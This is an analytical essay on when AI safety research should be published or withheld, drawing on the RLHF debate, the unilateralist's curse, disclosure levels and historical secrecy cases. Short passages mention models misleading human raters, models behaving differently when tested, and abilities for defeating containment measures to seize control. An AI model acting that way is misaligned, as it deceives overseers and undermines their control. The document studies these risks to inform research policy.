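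Another participant in that discussion suggested that researchers study safer questions rather than keep their results secret. Anthropic's researchers had tried to understand language models in general, so their findings were useful for many things. Someone who studies only how a model represents values is less likely to help anyone make it more powerful. The objection is that broad research may uncover problems nobody knew to look for.

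### The dispute over human feedback

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on this at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a first step towards alignment. He wanted to move on to harder problems, such as training AI systems to do work that people can't judge unaided, but most researchers he talked to thought that training with expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that it was practical.

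OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. When Christiano defended his research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that it had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

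Christiano answered that the underlying model had also become much better, that ChatGPT was easy for anyone to try, and that OpenAI could have got a similar result by training on good sample conversations. He thought people had been underestimating language models and would soon have noticed anyway.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought advanced AI might have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka expected more harm per dollar, perhaps three to five times the average for AI investment, because a good part of this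 money would go directly into building general AI.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved aggressively towards its users. Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were too poor to sell. He was relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, so this is weak evidence against Christiano's claim that sample conversations would have done nearly as well.

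None of these estimates isolates the effect of publishing. OpenAI both developed RLHF for language models and built ChatGPT, so it would have had the method even if it had never published a paper. Other companies could read about RLHF from 2017, yet according to Habryka, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set it up before ChatGPT was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had trained a research chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback, but one of the people behind it, Geoffrey Irving, had led similar work at OpenAI. So for five years the method seems to have spread mainly as people who knew it changed jobs, until ChatGPT's popularity persuaded other companies to use it. Withholding the papers would probably have changed little, though not releasing ChatGPT might have changed more.

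RLHF research may have had a larger effect through the models it required. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. Larger models then drove much of the field's progress. Again, the spillover began with doing the research, though competitors could also read OpenAI's papers on how performance improves with scale.

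Christiano also thought somebody else would have developed RLHF fairly soon. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this a dangerous argument. Each laboratory can make the same excuse about the others, and if they all act on it, the technology arrives sooner than if they had all held back. If RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work also did less good as well as less harm, because it brought forward the useful research that depended on RLHF by only a short time. He accepted that timing was the main effect, and said the same was true of most science and engineering.

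Christiano's other defence was that if developers hold back improvements, people go on underestimating AI, and progress then comes more suddenly when they realise their mistake. Conjecture rejects this as well. The disagreement is partly about when safety research is most productive. Christiano expected most of the effective work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thought slower progress at that stage was worth more than an extra year early on.

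### Leake's case for keeping almost everything private

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued that almost all ideas about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. Leake sees alignment as a race to succeed before somebody builds a superintelligence, and so considers an idea worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

Leake thought almost nothing passes this test. Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers and have far more money and computing power, so they gain more from any idea. Their task is also easier, because a few mistakes can turn a design for an aligned system into a design for an unaligned one. Leake also suspected that people who choose to work on alignment tend to reason better, which would mean they need other people's ideas less.

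The rule extends to minor results and to ideas already in print because, as Bostrom had warned, more discussion brings them to more people's notice. Leake answered the objection that nobody could solve alignment under these conditions by saying that it would be harder but possible, and that the existing practice of posting research openly was worse. Under the rule, anyone without a trusted circle should keep the idea to themselves or think about something other than AI.

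Another researcher replied to Leake that research on one problem normally helps with that problem more than with a neighbouring one, so Leake must believe that most alignment research does nothing for alignment. If so, the researcher argued, people should stop doing that research rather than do it in secret. The researcher also knew of very few, if any, capabilities insights that had come from alignment work.

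The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it looks. A third researcher compares current AI systems to aeroplanes in a world where nobody has built a rocket. Inventing rocket fuel there would be a big step towards rockets, but it wouldn't make any aeroplane fly faster. If advanced AI requires ideas that don't yet exist, part of such an idea could look harmless for years because it doesn't improve anything people can currently measure.

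A commenter argued that Leake's premise about the number of researchers supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would speed up by about 10%. If they instead stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by 50%.

This shows why it is misleading to count who could use an idea. In a race, the proportional gain matters. An idea that makes everyone 1% more productive speeds up both fields by 1%, whatever their size. An idea that saves somebody one year of work is worth 1% of a year's output to a field of 100 people, but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't support secrecy by itself, and for ideas of the second kind it favours publication. Leake needs the further claim that safety results are unusually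 useful for capabilities. (A bigger field does have a better chance of containing the one person who sees an unexpected use for an idea.)

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, which leaves nearly 16 times as much for everything else. The estimate depends on rough labels covering one week. Even accurate labels wouldn't show how much of the computing helped safety alone, because safety work can also advance capabilities, as the paper discusses.

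Leake's critics also doubted that capabilities researchers would act on alignment papers. Most of these researchers have their own plans for reaching advanced AI and more ideas than they can try, so they ignore a new one unless it has strong experimental results or comes from someone they respect.

This reply was stronger when all the readers were human. An AI agent can search thousands of obscure papers for useful tricks and test the promising ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that using AI systems to do AI research may speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. An agent can keep whichever ideas raise a benchmark score, but there is no comparable score for whether a model is trustworthy.

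It has also become harder to keep alignment results from capabilities researchers, because much alignment research now takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems. If such a company withholds a paper, academics and rivals don't see the idea, but the company's own capabilities researchers can still learn about it. Leake's advice makes most sense for an independent researcher with a result that already works in experiments, would improve any developer's product and has little to do with safety in particular, but very few alignment papers fit that description.

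### What attackers and defenders can do with a paper

Some readers may want to use published safety research to do harm. *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that alignment methods are dual-use and that people already use them for censorship and manipulation. For example, a technique that trains a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also train it to refuse questions about a massacre. The paper describes alignment research as necessary and doesn't call for stopping it, but it asks researchers to consider how others could abuse their methods.

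Secrecy would be a poor defence against the censorship of a widely used model. A government or company able to censor such a model normally has engineers who know how to train one, but people trying to detect the censorship would struggle without published research.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side already knows, what it can absorb and what it can act on. For attackers, this includes whether they would have found the result themselves or heard about it from one another, whether they read and understand research, and how much else they would need to use it. For defenders, it also matters how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

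Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what the author releases. A new insight mainly helps skilled groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. An author who worries about amateurs can therefore publish the idea and withhold the code, but one who worries about a hostile state might have to withhold the idea itself.

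Suppose a researcher finds a way to get past a chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbot runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix the weakness for everyone at once, so it makes sense to tell the company first and publish later, when the paper could help defenders more than attackers. But if people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them install the fix, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the old version. Publishing the same paper could then help attackers more.

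Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than argue that somebody else is about to publish the same thing. For setting a norm that many laboratories might share, this is a better test than Christiano's prediction about RLHF. It is less convincing for a lone researcher whose rivals won't follow the norm, because withholding the result then hinders follow-on research and prevents little misuse.

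### Software flaws as a model for AI

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the company and its critics both used arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often delay disclosure for only about a month. Other critics said that malicious people could build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat.

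Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on special features of software. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix over the internet. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well have discovered the same one independently.

Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits, which can't be updated like software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and it would be very hard to teach everyone not to. Software that detects artificial voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use detectors to practise evading them. In tests of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, the fakes left after one round of filtering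 were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Even outside AI, the software model has limits. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. At the far extreme, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

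Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't justify secrecy on its own. They were also writing about AI research as a whole. Safety research more often produces defences, such as better safeguards, and for those results the balance between preventing and aiding misuse should be more favourable.

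Since 2020, AI systems have begun to find software flaws in large numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that this ability can strengthen both defence and attack.

The flood of reports both strengthens and weakens the case for disclosure. Attackers with similar AI tools are more likely to find a flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. But if maintainers have thousands of reports to work through, a flaw is more likely to be still unfixed when it becomes public on a fixed date.

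If AI finds software flaws faster than they can be fixed, software becomes more like the AI misuses that Shevlane and Dafoe described, because defenders can no longer count on a quick remedy. Voice fraud is still no easier to patch, so Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against using software as a model for AI still holds. The old confidence in quick disclosure may need some justification within computer security too, unless AI learns to repair flaws as fast as it finds them. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the outcome for dual-use capabilities of this sort depends crucially on whether defences arrive before attacks.

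### Partial solutions that look complete

A safety result can also do harm by reassuring people too much. A developer reads that a method prevents a certain kind of deception, applies it, and releases a system it would otherwise have held back. The method may work as reported but fail in conditions its authors didn't test.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why this mistake is easy to make. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, which takes only a few successes. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when users try to provoke it or conditions change. A score of 99.9% on a safety test is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. At that failure rate, a service handling a million requests a day would fail about a thousand times, and a malicious user could search for those failures.

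RLHF is a real example of this worry. A model trained to please human raters may learn to give some answers that look good but are wrong in ways the raters can't see. Critics feared that RLHF would make developers feel safe and stop looking for deeper solutions. Christiano agreed that some bad answers look fine, but thought that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. Researchers could also use RLHF to produce and study realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

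False assurance is the weakest of the four reasons for secrecy. A developer can be just as overconfident about a method it keeps to itself, and it will hear from fewer people who know where the method fails. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes exaggerated claims of safety. A true but partial result can be an information hazard if readers mistake it for the whole solution. Bostrom notes, however, that the best response to dangerous partial information may be to provide more. Authors worried about misleading developers can publish the failed cases next to the successes. This won't help with executives who read only the headline or want an excuse to release a product, but they could find an excuse elsewhere.

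### Safety papers as training data

The text that language models learn from can include papers and forum posts about AI safety. A model that learns from many descriptions of AI systems deceiving their makers may become more likely to behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in the training data can be self-fulfilling, for good behaviour as well as bad. A model may also learn enough about how researchers test for deception to behave differently during a test, which would make the results worthless.

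Withholding papers would probably do little about the first problem. Novels, films and newspapers have supplied stories about treacherous machines for decades, and those stories would stay in the training data. Developers can address the problem more directly by changing the data. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding synthetic text to the usual mix improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method required no new algorithms, so other developers could adopt it fairly easily.

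The concern about tests is more serious because a few pages of detail could spoil one. Developers can leave such pages out of their training data, but every developer would have to do so, and a model that can search the web might still find them later. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing a test's purpose, general method and results, and sharing the exact questions only with people who need to run it. Other laboratories would then have to ask for the questions before repeating the work, which might deter some of them, as DuPont's and Celera's conditions deterred biologists.

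## Deciding whether to release a particular result

A researcher with an unpublished result has to weigh dangers like these against the research that secrecy would prevent. People who argue about publication rarely put numbers on either side, but Paul Christiano did in his reply to a February 2023 Conjecture post arguing that people who fear advanced AI should not help it arrive sooner.

### Seven hours for a month

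Christiano's model calculates the harm of safety research as a fraction of its benefit by multiplying three numbers, A, B and C. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much their safety research speeds up capabilities, relative to how much the same people would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, relative to the benefit of speeding up safety by a month.

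If A and B are both 10%, safety researchers are a tenth of all AI researchers and help capabilities a tenth as much as they could. Each month, they advance safety by a month and capabilities by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if C exceeded 100.

Christiano set C at 10, which he considered reasonably conservative. If advanced AI arrives a month earlier, the world loses a month of safety research and of every other useful preparation, such as writing laws. If safety research is one of ten equally valuable kinds of preparation, C is 10. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little preparation to lose, and he expected it to rise as the rest of the world began to respond to AI.

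| Assumption | A | B | C | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's inputs, small safety field | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Christiano's inputs, larger safety field | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Lost preparation matters ten times as much | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| Safety work helps capabilities as much as direct work does | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Safety work helps capabilities ten times as much as direct work does | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

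Christiano's best guess was about 1%. Cheaper computing and experience with products also bring advanced AI closer, and he thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of the total effect.

He thought the most interesting disagreement was over B. He had the impression that many people in AI safety put it near 100%, and near 1,000% for good alignment work. A critic in another discussion said that safety researchers try to picture much more advanced systems and so look for designs more interesting than a bigger version of the current one, which would be a reason for such high figures. Christiano replied that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field had consistently overrated such ideas compared with spending more money on larger models. If he is right, B is low because ideas from either group matter less than their authors think. That could change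 if scaling up stopped working and progress depended on new designs.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there is one safety researcher for every 300 people working on capabilities, which gives an A of about 0.3%. With Christiano's other inputs, the harm is only 0.3% of the benefit. The estimate is from 2023, and A is probably higher now. Oddly, safety research looks better in this model the more outnumbered its researchers are, because a tiny field can hardly affect capabilities but still produces all of the safety progress. Tamsin Leake drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance.

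Christiano also warned that avoiding risky subjects would slow safety research. If researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, he expected them to lose much more than 30% of their progress, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

### From a field to a single paper

Christiano wrote about choosing projects, and his inputs are averages over a field. Someone deciding whether to publish has already done the research, so the decision depends only on what other people would do with it. If C is 10, a paper that would advance safety research by a week is worth publishing unless it would also advance capabilities by more than about 17 hours. If C is 100, the limit falls to about an hour and 40 minutes.

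*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post, adapts Christiano's model to single papers. It redefines A as the number of people who will use the paper for safety relative to the number who will use it for capabilities, so a high A now favours publishing, whereas in the original model it increased the harm. A paper on the mathematical theory of agents would probably have a higher A than one on how to turn a language model into an agent. The post concedes that hard numbers are almost impossible to find and that people rarely judge their own important ideas honestly. Its author therefore recommended that researchers show a paper they are unsure about to someone more experienced before publishing it.

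Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought this was bad advice for beginners. In his experience, they greatly overestimate the harm their papers could do, and the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. He struggled to answer the model's questions about his own work, and he said he would publish fewer posts if he had to run each one past a senior colleague. Another commenter, who was quite worried that alignment research had sped up capabilities, agreed that a beginner's first papers were very unlikely to make much difference. The post's author later agreed with Nanda and said that the fear of helping capabilities, however indirectly, had held back their own progress.

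Averages are also misleading because spillover varies so much between results. A comment under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that a safety paper can do little to speed up general abilities, because AI companies already work on those as hard as they can. The commenter worried more about abilities that would help an AI system seize control but that companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. Few other people work on these abilities, so one paper could make a noticeable difference. By this reasoning, a trick that makes chatbots slightly better at everything may be safer to publish than a result with no commercial use.

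The model also leaves out how companies respond to safety results. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that these responses could make a catastrophe more likely ("p(doom)" is slang for its probability). For example, a company might refuse to release a system that it thinks has a 4% chance of causing a disaster. Someone then publishes a paper with a method that cuts the chance to 1%, and the company releases the system. The method works as claimed, and nobody has a false sense of security, but the risk from that system has risen from zero to 1%. An estimate of how far the new paper advanced each field would miss this. If the company had planned to release the system anyway, the same paper would have cut the risk by three quarters.

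### What a delay is worth

Secrecy lasts only until somebody else finds the result, so its value depends on who would find it and when. A company's engineers might discover a technique within three months because it improves their product, while safety researchers outside the company might take two years. Publishing would give the engineers the technique three months sooner and the safety researchers two years sooner, which is a strong reason to publish. If the engineers would take two years and the safety researchers three months, the technique would be a good candidate for secrecy.

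Authors may misjudge these dates. Conjecture warned that an idea that seems obvious to one person may not be obvious to anyone else, because few people work at the frontier of machine learning. It also argued that a small step taken early has large effects later, since progress often looks exponential for a while. One critic pointed out that exponential growth does not imply this. If capabilities double every year and a discovery advances them by a month, every later milestone arrives only one month sooner. A commenter sympathetic to Conjecture's conclusion agreed that its model was no evidence for the claim.

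Some months of preparation may also be more valuable than others. Christiano suggested it was plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the dangerous stage forward by only half a year, because investment and computing power take time to catch up. The world would lose a year of early preparation and get back half a year near the end. If time near the end is worth twice as much, the two cancel out. Christiano still thought that faster progress was probably harmful on balance by 2023, though less harmful than it looks when this effect is ignored.

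The strongest argument for waiting, which MIRI gave, is that nobody can withdraw a published result. For example, a researcher might think a result has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being harmful. If publishing would be worth 10 points in the first case and do 30 points of damage in the second, publishing at once is worth 2 points on average (8 minus 6). If waiting a year would reveal which kind of result it is, but reduce the value of a harmless one from 10 points to 7, waiting is worth 5.6 points on average (80% of 7), because the researcher would publish only a harmless result. Waiting is better as long as a harmless result keeps more than a quarter of its value.

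But all that advantage comes from what the researcher learns during the year. If the danger is as uncertain at the end of the year as before, the researcher faces the same choice with less to gain, and would have done better to publish at the start. A sensible delay therefore includes a plan for finding out whether the result is dangerous, such as testing whether it improves a model's performance or asking someone who builds models of that kind.

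Lost time is irreversible too. Research on Celera's genes seems never to have made up the extra year of restriction, and a safety result that arrives after developers have settled on a design may be useless. When the publishing post's author stressed that mistakes could be permanent, Nanda replied that almost any comment on the internet has irreversible consequences, so anyone who invokes irreversibility also has to argue that the consequences would be large.

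A fixed deadline is a simple way to keep a delay in publishing from lasting forever. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* proposed handling dangerous discoveries as security researchers handle software flaws, by telling the authorities and publishing after about 90 days. A critic replied that the right delay for an easy recipe for a new pandemic virus was infinite, because health officials would say that they had been working on defences for decades and would not finish soon. The author eventually accepted that the delay could last decades. A deadline works for software because somebody will usually fix the flaw. When nobody expects a fix, it makes more sense to set a date for reviewing the decision than a date for publishing.

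### When several people hold the same result

Several people may be able to release the same result, because they worked on it together, heard about it from a colleague or discovered it separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group tends to release too much, even if everyone in it is unselfish and unbiased.

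When several people hold a harmful result, any one of them can release it, so the most optimistic member decides, even though the group's average opinion may be quite accurate. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the result safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 50 people, it is about 92%. In general, if N people each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

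The name "unilateralist's curse" refers to the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

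The 40% figure depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. Alignment researchers who read the same forums and know one another will often make the same mistake. If all ten always agreed, the chance of release would be 5%. So the curse is weaker in a close-knit group than among strangers with different assumptions who discover the same thing.

People who hold the same result could discuss whether to publish it, but they may not know who the others are, and describing a dangerous idea in order to discuss it may itself release it. People who can't talk to each other can still correct for the curse. Someone inclined to publish can reason that the decision matters only if nobody else would publish. In that case everyone else has judged the result harmful, and they may have noticed a danger that the would-be publisher missed. In one of the paper's models, a lone agent should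 go ahead whenever the estimated net benefit is positive, but each of four agents should go ahead only if it is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

This reasoning can go too far, as the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains. If everyone follows it and stays silent, the others' silence is no longer evidence of their opinions, so anyone who thinks the result is good should trust their own judgement and publish. But if everyone does that, silence becomes evidence again, and the original reasoning applies. In the post's mathematical model, a stable solution is for people who think a result is good to publish it only some of the time. With 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time, and good and harmful results equally common, someone who thinks a result is good should publish it with a probability of about 15%.

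The following table applies five rules to the same 15 people, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of withholding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it is good publishes it | 99% | almost zero |
| Anyone who thinks it is good publishes it 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One member decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| The majority decides | 2% | 2% |
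| Any member can block publication | almost zero | 99% |

Individual restraint helps, but it is a poor substitute for a vote. Even letting one arbitrary person decide protects against harmful releases better than having 15 people guess one another's opinions. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting the tallest person decide, which would remove the bias towards release, but they don't expect people to adopt this rule. If a real vote is impossible, they suggest imagining one and publishing only if a majority would probably approve.

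Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such independence. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the pressure to conform used to be so strong that a bias towards acting alone may have brought independent action closer to the right level. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that pressure has probably weakened.

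In AI safety, researchers face different pressures. A scientist who needs a paper for a conference or a promotion has reasons to see a result as harmless, and should correct for the curse. The anxious beginners Nanda described are already too cautious, and telling them to be more cautious would make things worse.

### When one objector can block release

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse, where the most pessimistic member of the group decides. If ten people hold a harmless result, each has a 5% chance of thinking it dangerous, and any of them can block publication, then at least one will block it 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as a form of the same problem and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

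In a research group that adopts strict secrecy, each new reader of a draft may be able to block it, so a paper reviewed by many careful people could easily go unpublished even though most of them thought it was fine. Outsiders may complain if the group releases a harmful paper, but they can't complain about a useful paper they have never heard of, so the problem is hard to notice.

Some vetoes are still worth having. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, proposes one for "exfohazards", information that is dangerous if it gets out. Under this rule, if a researcher shares a result they consider dangerous, the recipient should keep it secret even if they disagree, unless they would have known it anyway. The clarified version gives a veto only to the person who passed on the information, so it does not let any worried bystander silence other people's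 work, as one reader feared. The rule is meant to make people safe to confide in, so cautious researchers can get criticism they would otherwise do without.

The exception for independent knowledge is harder to apply than it looks. Ruthenis notes that hearing a secret may nudge the listener, without their fully noticing, towards research that leads to the same result. The listener then believes the discovery was independent and feels free to publish it. Dated notes might help settle such cases, but only if the listener wrote them before hearing the secret.

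### The options between silence and publication

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. Under L0, researchers publish the code, data and tests as far as the law allows. Under L1, they publish the work but leave out the prompts, model weights or attack details that would help others build or misuse powerful systems. Under L2, they give sensitive material to vetted outsiders who will try to repeat or break the result. Under L3, they announce that a result exists and explain why they are withholding it, then release the material once the danger has passed.

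These levels roughly match the options that researchers already use, and the options differ most in who can take the work further.

| Option | Who can build on the result | Who can criticise it | Who might leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication (L0) | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody, since it is already public |
| Result without its method (L1) | Mainly people who can work out what is missing | Anyone can question the claim, but fewer can test it | People who know the method |
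| Trusted readers (L2) | Chosen readers, if the terms allow it | The same readers | Any of the readers |
| Delay (L3) | Only the holders at first, and anyone later | The same people | The holders during the delay |

Delaying publication limits how many people know the secret and eventually lets everyone use the result, so it suits a danger that will pass. If the danger is permanent, sharing the result only with trusted readers is better, because at least some people can use it. Leaving out the method is most useful when the finding matters more than the technique, for instance when researchers show that a popular safeguard fails. Other researchers then know to look for a replacement, though attackers also know that the safeguard is worth attacking.

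The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the result in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five readers and 33% with twenty. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* is too pessimistic in concluding that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone, since GCHQ and its American counterpart kept public-key encryption to themselves for years. But intelligence agencies can prosecute employees who talk, and an alignment researcher has no such power over twenty friends who receive a draft by email.

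Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* is meant to limit the number of readers in advance. The company marks every internal project as secret, private or public. Employees may discuss secret projects only with named individuals and private ones only with certain groups. They can share public ones with anyone but should still use discretion. Under the rules, set out in Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, employees who are questioned directly should also admit that the company is hiding some things and explain why. This is more open than MIRI's reported rule against asking colleagues what they were working on, and it lets outsiders know there may be something to ask for.

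*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* aims mainly to make safety claims checkable. The paper compares its approach to that of the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and records of side effects so that readers can judge whether a drug works, but don't publish the recipe for making it. Similar disclosure in AI safety would restore much of the criticism that secrecy prevents. It would do less for progress, because the vetted outsiders at L2 are there to test the work, and someone who wants to develop it further might not qualify.

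Publication doesn't guarantee criticism either. In a pilot study for the same paper, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but independent checks are evidently not routine. An unpublished result given to two testers who have agreed to try to refute it may therefore get more scrutiny than a published paper.

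None of the disclosure levels allows complete silence, since even L3 requires an announcement. Gidney's experience with the quantum circuits suggests that news of a solution can help other people find it. For most safety results, this is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting outsiders know that something has been withheld. But if the main secret is that a result is possible at all, the announcement could give away most of what the authors wanted to protect.

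### Who should make the decision

If researchers are allowed to withhold dangerous results, someone must judge which results are dangerous. Navaie proposes that a committee review each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, companies could use their own safety teams in place of the outside expert, but they would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception.

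The committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It would also have to state whether redaction or controlled access would reduce that harm, which level of disclosure applies, and when to review the decision. Failing to answer any of these questions would count against restricting the material. The members would sign a public record of the kinds of material they had withheld, and anyone could appeal to a second committee in which at least half the members were new.

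This procedure requires researchers to justify secrecy, whereas MIRI's policy required them to justify publication. It also makes free riding harder, since an outsider would have to see the result and put their name to the decision. However, more people learn the secret, and an independent researcher with one worrying idea may be unable to assemble such a committee.

In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy called for a public debate among alignment researchers about an information hazard policy, because she needed guidelines for her own research and assumed that others did too. One commenter objected that alignment researchers should not write the guidelines alone, because the rules would affect the wider machine-learning community, whose work was a large part of the proposed discussion. The commenter added that people tend to become defensive about rules that others impose on them. Kosoy answered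 that she was asking only for rules that alignment researchers would apply to their own work. She wanted to withhold results from machine-learning researchers, most of whom did not share her view of the risks, and she thought much of their work was actively harmful.

Kosoy is right that a group can't ask people for permission to keep a secret from them. But her group also needs those people's knowledge. To estimate whether a result would speed up capabilities, alignment researchers have to know what capabilities researchers have already tried, what limits their progress and which papers they read. If alignment researchers never ask, they may withhold ideas that every large company already has, and publish a result that turns out to be what capabilities researchers were missing.

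Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about who should vote on a risky action. If only those able to carry it out can vote, the outcome may favour action, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect. A dangerous result can't be shown to everyone, but a much larger group could help write the criteria for release and leave a few people to apply them.

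Someone else in the 2020 discussion suggested starting with something easier, such as a page of advice and a list of trusted people willing to give confidential feedback. This would have helped with a gap in Conjecture's policy. A reader complained that the policy explained how to handle secrets but, apart from a short list of presumed hazards, left project leaders and a coordinator to decide what should be secret. Written criteria will always leave hard cases, and an author who faces one needs to talk to someone who knows how AI systems are built and has no stake in whether the paper is published.

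## Results withheld for safety, from nuclear fission to encryption

Earlier cases can inform advice on withholding results, but AI safety has few that outsiders can examine. Physicists, virologists and cryptographers have all withheld results because they feared the consequences, and OpenAI did so with a language model in 2019. The useful questions about each case are what the researchers withheld and from whom, who could still build on it, whether others found it anyway, and whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

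### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting, and by February physicists everywhere could read about it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, worried that if each split nucleus released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei and the reaction might grow into an explosion.

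On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was probably also looking for neutrons released by fission. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, reporting in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others in New York had reached the same result and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. When a colleague cabled Paris to propose that the French do the same, Joliot-Curie answered that the idea was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work.

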